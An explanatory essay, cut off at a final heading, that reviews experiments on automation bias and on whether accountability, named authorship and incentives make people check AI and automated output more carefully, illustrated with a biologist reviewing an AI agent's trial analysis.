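# Accountability and named responsibility as remedies for automation bias in AI-assisted research

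## Automation bias, accountability and what authors of research answer for

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists described it among pilots in the 1990s, and later researchers found it among doctors reading scans. It is now a concern in scientific research too, because scientists hand whole pieces of work to AI systems and publish the results under their own names. One proposed remedy is to make a particular person answer for the result. Journals, research funders and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) already hold human authors responsible for whatever AI contributed. The hope that this improves checking rests on accountability experiments, most of which did not involve machines.

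A biologist gives the raw data from a drug trial to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. An hour later she has a cleaned data table, the code, three figures and a page of results indicating that the drug works. She can read the page and look over the figures in ten minutes. Running the code herself, comparing the cleaned table with the raw one and opening the cited papers would take two days. Verification means checking an aid's output against an independent source such as raw data, code or a cited paper, so only the two-day job counts. The agent's last twenty analyses were sound. Her name will be on the paper, and she has to decide how much to check.

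A researcher who uses an AI agent to analyze trial data can make two kinds of error. She makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the agent did not report it, such as its having dropped forty patients with incomplete records. She makes a commission error if she follows the agent's advice although better evidence at hand contradicts it. For example, she might keep a statistical test the agent recommended that treats every measurement as independent, even though the trial protocol shows that nurses measured each patient three times.

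The terms "omission error" and "commission error" both come from aviation. As an example of the first, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a pilot who leaves a drift in altitude uncorrected because the autopilot raised no alarm, although the altimeter and the flight plan disagree. For commission errors, they cite a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence, which they liken to negligence, from people who look at it and defer to the machine anyway. They do not count a failure to check as automation bias when an unreasonable workload left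 no time for it. This exclusion matters for any remedy aimed at the person, because accountability can only prompt checks that the person had the time and means to make.

### Responsibility, accountability and legal liability

People often don't distinguish between these three in everyday speech. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly. If the head of the laboratory tells the biologist to make sure the analysis is right, the biologist has that duty even if nobody ever asks her about it. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. The biologist is accountable if she knows that a statistician will ask her on Tuesday why forty patients are missing, and will judge her answer. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, makes much the same distinction, between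 an obligation fixed in advance and a readiness to account for what one did.

Legal liability concerns who must pay or be punished under the law. If a hospital changes its doses because of the paper and patients come to harm, a court may order the university to pay damages. That can happen years later, and the biologist may never have considered it when deciding whether to open the code.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides accountability into explaining one's conduct to a forum, facing the forum's questions and judgement, and bearing consequences, and notes that more of one need not bring more of the others. For example, an institution can threaten heavy penalties but rarely ask anyone for an explanation.

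Named responsibility means publicly attaching an identified person to a piece of work or to a check on it. The most familiar case is the list of authors at the head of a paper. Much of the dispute is about whether a name on that list also produces accountability, in the sense just given.

### Why expecting to explain a decision might change it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a model in which people want approval and want to avoid mental effort. If they know what their audience thinks, the easiest thing to do is agree. If they don't know, they have to imagine what a critic might object to and address it beforehand. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they put most of their effort into defending it.

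Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three predictions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were confidential and put only a number on them. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these knew nothing about the other person's politics, while others knew the person was liberal or conservative. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position. Two scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing only one side of the issue and 3 means recognising competing considerations without connecting them.

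| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity, thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (confidential) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability to a stranger made people's thinking more complex if they thought before taking a side, and less complex if they had already taken one. People who thought first and knew their audience's views also shifted their stated opinions towards those views, in either direction. The effects were clear but modest, at most about half a point on the scale, and the experiment used political questions without right answers, so participants had no errors to find.

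Ten years later, in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the literature on when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect or makes it worse. They concluded that accountability helps under fairly narrow conditions: people must know before they decide that they will be held accountable, they must not know their audience's views, and the audience must care more about how they reach the decision than about which decision they reach.

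An earlier study by Tetlock gives more direct evidence on timing than the 1989 experiment, in which all the accountable participants knew they were accountable before taking a position. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on decisions under accountability, describes the study, which examined the excessive weight people give to the evidence they see first. Accountability reduced that error only in participants who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. For the biologist, this would mean knowing about the statistician's questions before she opens the agent's results. If a query reaches her after she has submitted the paper, she is more likely to defend the analysis than to re-examine it.

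The condition about the audience's views is harder to meet outside a laboratory. Wilkins points out that most people answer to managers or voters, whose wishes they know well enough. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that simulated an advertising meeting with staff from several agencies, accountability sometimes led these professionals to stress the information their own constituencies would accept over the most accurate information. Similarly, having to explain herself to co-authors who all hope that the drug works gives a biologist little reason to look for the missing patients.

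Thinking harder can also mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from relevant facts, sometimes mixed with irrelevant ones. Those held accountable let the irrelevant facts dilute their predictions more than the others did, presumably because they were trying to take everything into account. Tetlock later told *The Atlantic*, in a passage reprinted by the Association for Psychological Science, that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgement.

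Accountability can take many forms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, wrote about intelligence analysts, who might answer to equals or superiors, to friendly or adversarial colleagues, and to people who do or don't tolerate dissent. An instruction to "hold someone accountable" doesn't specify any of these conditions.

### Process and outcome accountability

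Process accountability means having to answer for how one reached a decision, while outcome accountability means having to answer for how the decision turned out. The biologist is under process accountability if the statistician asks which parts of the analysis she checked and how. She is under outcome accountability if her standing depends on whether other laboratories get the same result.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that the laboratory literature mostly favours process accountability over outcome accountability. In various experiments, process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and invest less in failing courses of action. One explanation is that people who answer for results they cannot fully control grow anxious and rigid, while people who answer for their procedure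 know they will be safe if it was defensible. Another is that telling people to be accurate doesn't show them how.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Participants in the process conditions usually did not know what their evaluators regarded as a good procedure, so they had to find one they could defend to anyone. Employees know the approved procedure because their organisation has written it down, so process accountability may teach them to follow it even where it is defective. Patil and colleagues also noticed that experimenters usually promised the process group an interview about its reasoning, while several outcome groups got only a bonus for being right. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may have come from treating participants as people with something to contribute.

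Later studies cast doubt on these findings. The best-known demonstration that process accountability keeps people from sticking with a failing investment is a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw. Its entry in an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2021, as failed. Sluga compared the two kinds of accountability in a series of tasks and found small, variable differences that favoured outcome accountability as often as process accountability. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found in two experiments that neither kind affected people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) reports a null result for both kinds on moral judgements, and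 adds that there is still no convincing theory of why accountability should reduce bias.

Sluga's results bear only on the choice between process and outcome accountability, since he mostly compared one accountable group with another. The null results on losses and on moral judgement are more troubling, because neither kind of accountability helped. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), a forecasting study, suggests holding people accountable for both. Forecasters who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and they shared knowledge better than those who answered for outcome alone. But forecasters find out whether they were right, whereas many published findings are never tested again, so process may be the only thing researchers can be asked about in time.

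### The argument for named responsibility, in four steps

The case for using authors' names against automation bias has four parts.

1. People who review the output of AI systems show automation bias.
2. People who expect to answer for a decision check more.
3. Attaching a person's name to a piece of work makes that person expect to answer for it.
4. The rules of research attach names in a way that has this effect.

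If any of these is false, the rules will not make anyone check better, though they may still be worth having, for instance because they settle who is to blame.

Step 1 has the most evidence behind it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies came from healthcare. The usual measure was how often people agreed with a wrong AI recommendation. In one study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80 percent to 20 among the least experienced and from 82 percent to about 46 among the most experienced. But three of the studies found no automation bias. In one of them, participants followed the advice when it suited their existing stereotypes, a different fault that might need a different remedy.

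Romeo and Conti do not list scientific research among their fields, and most of their studies had people judge one recommendation about one case. A finished analysis with its code takes much more checking. They cite an earlier review according to which undue trust grows as verification gets harder, so the problem could well be worse for the biologist than for the radiologists.

The experiments on political opinions are not enough to support **Step 2**. They measured how people thought, and someone can think in a complex way about an AI agent's summary without opening the data. The closest early test is an experiment from 2000 in which students flew a simulator with an automated aid. The step would also fail if accountable people put their extra effort into preparing a justification or into material unrelated to the error.

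**Step 3** is easy to take for granted. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) lists four things that, according to the 1999 review, make people feel accountable: being watched, expecting that others can trace an act to them (identifiability), expecting to have to give reasons, and expecting consequences to follow from an assessment. A name on a paper provides identifiability, but it does not by itself ensure that someone will ask for reasons, as senior doctors do on a hospital ward round. Tetlock and colleagues had participants sign their names to strengthen their sense of accountability, but the participants also expected a recorded conversation, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the signature. A scientist who has signed thirty papers and never had to explain an analysis might reasonably expect not to have to explain the next one.

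However, Gill and colleagues argue that making work more visible can create the first three of these expectations without any formal sanction. Researchers probably feel more accountable when their names are on open data and code that any rival can run than when their names are on a summary.

**Step 4** depends on how the rules are worded and how institutions apply them. Authorship criteria, such as those of the medical journal editors, have the advantage that authors know before they begin that they will have to sign. The other conditions are less certain to be met. If an editor or funder asks questions only after somebody else has found an error, the author is in effect answering for the outcome and already has a published position to defend. Uncertainty about who was supposed to check also weakens accountability. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among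 teachers* (2026) argues that teachers will feel less answerable for a decision if they can reply that the model suggested it, or that the policy named nobody to check. A very precise rule carries a different risk, which Patil and colleagues describe for organisations with known standards. If a journal asks only for a statement about the use of AI, authors can supply the statement and leave the code unread.

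## The flight-simulator experiment in which accountable students made fewer errors

In a 2019 literature review, Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability among people working with an automated aid. The earlier one, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the best-known early test of whether people check more when they expect to answer for a decision. It belongs to a series of studies in which students flew a simulated aircraft. Another study in the series measured how many errors the aid caused, and the accountability result is hard to judge without that number.

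### A fallible monitor beside reliable gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the companion study. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone in a cubicle in front of a screen with four panels. In one panel, they used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, a continuous task that took most of their attention. A second panel showed the aircraft moving from left to right across a map, and whenever it passed a red or blue triangle, the student had to press the button of that colour. A third had gauges with red zones at both ends of the scale. When a gauge went into the red, the student had ten seconds to press its button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together.

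For half the students, the last panel showed messages from an automated monitor, which announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could miss events or give bad instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The other half had no monitor and had to watch for everything themselves.

After two short practice runs with feedback, every student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in total. The monitor handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no alert for six, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. For the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so a student who followed it would make a commission error.

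| Average per student | With the monitor | Without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the monitor was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the monitor noticed 97 percent of the six unannounced events, while students with it noticed about 59 percent. Skitka's discussion gives the second figure as 65 percent, but those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which means they noticed about 59 percent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which reported on the published version of the study, also gives their miss rate as 41 percent. The 65 may be a slip, since it is also the percentage of wrong instructions that the students obeyed. The scoring was also generous,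 because any reaction to an event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button.

The commission errors are more striking because the students knew that the gauges were always right. All the students with the monitor could still recall this at the end of the session, yet only one of them resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Overall, students with the monitor still responded correctly to about five more events in every hundred, because it helped so much with the ordinary ones. Likewise, the biologist's AI agent probably makes her work better on average, so the useful question is whether she can keep that benefit and catch more of the errors.

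Warning people that the machine is fallible did not achieve this. The students even underestimated the monitor, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent.

### Handing over responsibility to the monitor

After the flights, the students with the monitor rated how far they agreed that it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Social psychologists had long known that people work less hard at a task they share with others, and Skitka and her colleagues suspected that something similar happens when people share a task with a computer. According to Aviation Today, they also thought that people want to save effort and treat computers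 as authorities.

The correlations are suggestive, but they come from only 39 students, who answered the questions after the flights. A student who had spent an hour following the monitor's recommendations might well say afterwards that it had taken over the job, whatever her reason for following them. Agreement that the monitor made one's responses more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly (0.44 and 0.59), so the figures do not single out responsibility as the cause.

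Another pair of correlations in the same table conflicts with Skitka's text. In the table, students who gave higher estimates of how often the monitor gave bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, as one would expect if suspicion leads to checking. But Skitka concludes in the text that the students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors. Either the text or the table's labels must be wrong.

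If people make these errors partly because they feel the machine has taken over the job, making them responsible for it again might help. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already tested this in a simulated cockpit with two different groups of participants. Automation bias was significantly rarer among those who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance.

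Perceived accountability could predict good checking without causing it, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and look at their instruments more often. To test whether accountability itself makes a difference, experimenters have to assign what each group is accountable for and then compare the groups.

### What the accountable students did differently

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment, students had to justify both their strategies and their outcomes in simulated flights, according to Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Making them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both omission and commission errors. Cummings adds that their performance on the whole task improved. The improvement matters because students who looked at the gauges more might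 have steered worse or responded late to ordinary events, in which case accountability would only have replaced some errors with others.

The finding covers only accountability for overall performance and for accuracy. The students had several things to do at once, and someone who expected to answer only for smooth steering would have had good reason to watch the moving target and leave the gauges to the monitor. Similarly, a researcher accountable to her funder for finishing on time has a reason to accept the agent's analysis as it stands. Accountability seems to direct effort towards whatever people expect to be asked about, so it matters a great deal whether anyone will ask about accuracy.

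The experiment met several of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock thought necessary. The students must have known they were accountable before they finished flying, or accountability could not have affected their errors. They also had no position to defend at the start, unlike an author who has already submitted a paper.

The audience was also favourable to accuracy, even though its views were known. Every student could guess that the experimenter wanted them to press the right button, so they could please the experimenter by being accurate. A biologist whose co-authors all hope that a drug works can't count on pleasing them that way.

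The experiment provides little evidence for choosing between process and outcome accountability, because its participants faced both. Process and outcome are also unusually closely linked in a simulator. A student who scans the gauges regularly will catch nearly all the errors, and the computer's record will show it. A scientist, by contrast, can check an analysis carefully and still publish a false result, or check nothing and publish a correct one by luck.

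### Two kinds of error and two ways to prevent them

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that omission and commission errors have different causes, and attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance. When the monitor misses a problem, nothing on the screen prompts the student to look at a gauge, so she will notice the problem only if she checks the gauges habitually. Expecting questions gives her a reason to keep checking, since "the monitor didn't alert me" is a poor answer to someone who has already explained that the monitor misses things.

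They attributed commission errors partly to people failing to take the contrary information into account and partly to people believing that the aid's judgement is better than their own. Jovchevski and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between not looking and deferring, and call the two "weak" and "strong" automation bias.

Accountability could plausibly help with both causes. It could lead a student who would otherwise have pressed the button without looking to glance at the gauge first. Wilkins quotes Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as describing accountability as "pressure to attend to more information", which fits this case well. A student who has looked and seen a disagreement needs a reason to side with the gauge. The experimenter had told students in the simulator that the gauge was always right, so a student who had to justify her choice had a good justification only for following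 the gauge.

The companion study gives some reason to think that the larger problem was students not looking at the gauges. Students put the monitor's accuracy at about 82 percent and knew that the gauges were perfect, so it is hard to see why they would choose the monitor two times in three if they had looked at both. But some may have deferred to the computer without thinking about percentages, and correlations from a questionnaire can't show how many did.

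The difference matters for research. Suppose the biologist recalculates one of the AI agent's figures and gets a different answer. Nobody has told her that her calculation is always right. If the agent is a better statistician than she is, which is now quite likely, she may reasonably conclude that the mistake is hers. Accountability would still give her a reason to recalculate the figure, and perhaps to find out why the answers differ. But it would not show her which answer to believe, and the agent's might be easier to defend to her colleagues.

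### Which features of the simulator carry over to research

The participants were students with ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake beyond the session. A scientist might do better because she knows her field and cares about her reputation, but she might also gain less from accountability if she already feels responsible for her work. Professionals can react differently from students. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, imposed accountability on members of airline-type cockpit crews, it made no significant difference to performance.

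The eight trials in the companion study also lasted only a little over an hour in total, and Wilkins points out that most accountability experiments have been brief and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A student can stay alert for an hour because someone will question her at the end, but a scientist may use AI agents every day for years. If the effect wears off unless someone renews it, a signature at submission will do little for an analysis that the scientist accepted eight months earlier.

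Wilkins was more concerned that the experimenter had influenced participants in the earlier studies. He writes that the researcher acted as an authority figure and was present throughout, and that people comply more when an authority is nearby. He tried to remove this influence in an experiment with 40 people who played a simulation game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources the players shared, their own scores and the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, or in any of the six measures of workload.

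This is weak evidence that accountability works without an authority present. The players were cooperating with the automated partner and did not have to catch its errors. People who think nobody is recording their game also have little reason to try, so the difference between the groups may come from being recorded as much as from having to explain oneself. The biologist is somewhere between the two groups. She works alone, but her data and code may become public, and somebody might ask about them.

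The other experiment that Wilkins found supports the simulator result but has similar limits. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who had been made accountable.

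Both experiments used aids that were wrong fairly often. Even the better aid in the combat task failed one time in five. In the companion flight study, the monitor made an error every five or six minutes (12 in about 67 minutes), so a student who kept checking would soon have found one. The biologist's agent, however, has produced twenty sound analyses in a row. She could check carefully for weeks and find nothing, and it is not known whether expecting questions would keep her checking for that long.

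The largest difference is in how much effort a check takes. Every error in the simulator was visible on the same screen as the monitor's message, a few centimetres away, so checking took only a glance. The students were busy steering, so even a glance took some effort, but accountability only had to change where they looked. To get the biologist to verify her whole analysis, it would have to make her give up two days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task and the interface as well as with accountability. The flight experiment varied accountability while keeping the task and the interface about as favourable to checking as they could be.

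More recent work suggests that accountability may matter for harder tasks too. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on people who use generative AI at work, with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. Participants with little accountability for monitoring the AI's output were more inclined to neglect checking it and to confirm false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this effect stronger. Complacency was also less likely to lead to commission errors among people who answered for the outcome of their performance, which is another small point in favour of outcome accountability.

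These results are encouraging for the biologist, because her task is complex and she is probably busy. However, one of the main things Le and Kunz measured was willingness to oversee AI output, and many people never get round to checks they are willing to do. A strong effect of *low* accountability under a heavy workload also doesn't mean that high accountability can give busy people more time to check.

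Some of the biologist's checks are quick, though. She can discover that the agent dropped forty patients by comparing the patient counts in the raw and cleaned tables. That takes a few seconds and has a clear right answer, much like reading a gauge. Finding out that nurses measured each patient three times means reading the trial protocol, which might take half an hour. Reproducing the whole analysis takes far longer and requires judgement at every step. The simulator result gives fairly good grounds for expecting accountability to improve the first check, provided that somebody will ask her about it, but much weaker grounds for expecting her to spend two days reproducing the analysis.

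## Later tests with pilots, recruiters and people checking AI-extracted data

Accountability reduced errors among students in a flight simulator, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it made no significant difference among professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated trips in a glass cockpit, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation sometimes missed an event or reported one that was not happening. When the researchers went back over the results, however, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

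Aviation Today describes one of the errors. On a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, the warning system gave a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

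Airlines may not get pilots to check more by instilling a sense of accountability, because the checking may have produced the feeling. A pilot who has just cross-checked every warning has good reason to call herself accountable. Conscientiousness could also explain both the checking and the feeling, as it could in the study by Burdick and colleagues. The pilots' own accounts were not very reliable either, because they tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. The researchers found the link between accountability and checking only by searching the data afterwards, which makes a coincidence more likely.

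The researchers' attempt to induce accountability is a better test, but it could have failed in two ways. The instructions may not have made the pilots feel more accountable, since pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers. Or the pilots may have felt more accountable without checking more. Telling these apart requires giving people different instructions, then measuring both how accountable they feel and how much they check.

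### Recruiters who learned that the law made them responsible

Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, did this with 93 people who played recruiters. Nine in ten were full-time students, most of them in psychology. A dashboard rated ten applicants for head of marketing, then ten for a job running a psychosocial facility. Participants had up to ten minutes per job to pick and rank the best five.

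The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard rated two applicants too highly although they lacked an essential qualification, and one too low because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Its front page showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so people had to open the applicants' own pages and compare them with a printed job description to find an error. Software recorded which pages people opened, how often they clicked and how long they stayed.

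The control group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read how the AI had extracted and scored the applications, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. A third group read instead about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. This group also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

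| Average per participant | Control (28 people) | Warned of errors (33) | Told they were responsible (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they checked because they felt responsible under the GDPR (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Chat transcripts opened, second job | 1.21 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
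| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The third group reported feeling more responsible but did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure of checking. The warned group opened significantly more detail pages for the first job and significantly more transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations for the second. Those transcripts dealt with personality and contained none of the planted errors, so some of the extra checking was misdirected.

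The evidence that the third group felt more responsible is weaker than it looks. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR. The other groups had read nothing about the GDPR, so they had little reason to agree, however responsible they felt. The third group's higher score may mainly show that they remembered their instructions. Agreeing with the statement also meant reporting that they had checked the dashboard, which the software's record does not support.

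The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. But the responsible and control groups had only about 30 people each, which gives a comparison between them about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Reaching the usual standard of an 80 percent chance would take about 100 people per group. In the first task, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in detail pages opened runs from 3.9 fewer in the responsible group to 8.2 more. The control group opened about eight, so the data are compatible with responsibility halving the amount of checking or doubling it.

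The warning's effect, about seven extra pages, lies inside the same interval. The difference between the warned and responsible groups, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, also falls just short of significance (p is about 0.08). The warning made a significant difference on only four of eighteen measures of checking, three of which concern the same transcripts. So the experiment supports warnings somewhat more than responsibility, but it does not establish that warnings work better.

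Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that accountability helps when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. This fits the study badly, because its instructions led participants to expect questions about their reasoning. The second explanation is more convincing. People in a laboratory expect to be evaluated whatever their instructions say, so the control group may already have felt fairly responsible.

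Participants who used the applicants' pages more tended to choose more suitable applicants, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.49. Yet the warned group chose no better than the control group, although it rated its own decisions significantly higher. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since every group picked more than four suitable applicants out of five. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with much worse hiring decisions. Participants showed little bias when they chose alone, but followed the AI's picks about 90 percent of the time when those picks were severely biased.

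### Checking numbers from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) used the task closest to research work. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a number that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from business travel and commuting in 2020. Participants accepted the number or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the numbers by hand to control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

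The design varied three things independently:

- The first three numbers were either all correct or all wrong.
- Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct value.
- Half learned just before starting that the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95.

Beck and colleagues then scored every participant on the last seven tables, four with a wrong number and three with a correct one. They counted missed errors separately from correct numbers that participants had flagged.

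The bonus had no significant effect on either kind of mistake or on overall accuracy. Having to type in the correct value made people flag fewer numbers, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct numbers. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics, attitudes and time spent. Neither score is impressive, since flagging all seven numbers without reading anything would have scored 57 percent.

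Flagging an error creates far more work for a biologist than typing a number. If she decides that her AI agent chose the wrong statistical test, she may have to redo the analysis, the figures and half the text. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge whether a number is right and others correct it. In a laboratory, a colleague who would not have to redo the analysis might find it easier to say that it is wrong.

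The bonus had no effect, but this is weaker evidence against accountability than it may seem. The bonus rewarded accuracy, but participants would not have to explain their answers. A prize for the top tenth also gives little incentive to people who expect to finish in the middle. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best. Some had written to the researchers to say they found the task interesting.

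Lack of knowledge was probably a larger obstacle than lack of effort. Participants caught 82 percent of garbled numbers, such as those with two digits changed, and 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules for what to count, although those rules were on the screen. One correct number looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a distinction in emissions accounting, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it.

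The biologist's missing patients are like a number from the wrong column, because she can notice the error by comparing two tables. Her agent's mistaken assumption that repeated measurements are independent is more like the errors most participants missed. She knows far more about her field than an online worker knows about emissions accounting, but she may know no more about statistics than her agent does. Expecting to answer for the analysis would not teach her statistics, but it might lead her to ask a statistician before submitting the paper.

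The accuracy of the first three numbers made no difference to how people treated the rest. In earlier studies that Kupfer and colleagues cite, however, people who encountered a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards. Perhaps the results differ because participants had to notice the emissions errors for themselves, and those who missed them could not learn from them. Kupfer and colleagues propose planting errors in working systems and pointing them out to anyone who overlooks them. A laboratory could do the same with an AI agent's analyses, provided it removed the planted errors before publication.

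Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the three experimental changes. People who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct numbers. Scepticism helped because the AI got four out of seven numbers wrong. It would help much less with an agent that is nearly always right.

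### Higher stakes and more effort

The penalty for mistakes was larger in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025). Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. For one group, the disease was mild, and they could lose some or all of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. For the other, it was life-threatening, and they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 percent.

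The high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate and accepted significantly more of its wrong advice. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept that answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the high-stakes group, a difference that just missed significance. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they went wrong when the AI was right.

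In Johnson's low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to reject good advice. Johnson concludes that under high stakes, longer deliberation was associated with deferring to the AI even when it was wrong. The published odds ratios suggest a milder conclusion, since each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds of keeping a correct answer in the low-stakes group but made almost no difference in the high-stakes group.

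In Johnson's view, people found it hard to confirm their own judgements and turned to the AI under pressure. They had a tutorial and a picture, but no independent reading to settle a disagreement. Financial stakes are not the same as having to explain oneself, so the result is only a warning about accountability. It does show that people can put in more effort and still come to trust the AI more.

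Having to give reasons does not reliably help either. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments, done without AI, in which people who had to justify their judgements were no more accurate and did not change their methods, but became less confident in the judgements they had to justify. If the same happens to people using AI, their lower confidence could make them more willing to accept its answers.

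An experiment with a simulation game illustrates another way effort can be misdirected. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports the results of the game, which Wilkins had first described in his thesis. Each player ran a hospital next to one run by an AI, and the two could lend each other doctors, nurses and surgeons.

Wilkins found that players who expected an interview took longer over their decisions and lent their AI partner about 14 members of staff, compared with 9 among the other players. The AI's hospital treated 58 patients when players expected an interview and 53 when they didn't, while the players' own hospitals treated 80 and 83. Accountability clearly altered what the players did, but the two hospitals together did not treat significantly more patients (138 against 136). Perhaps the players expected generosity to be easier to defend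 in an interview.

### Rejecting advice that was right

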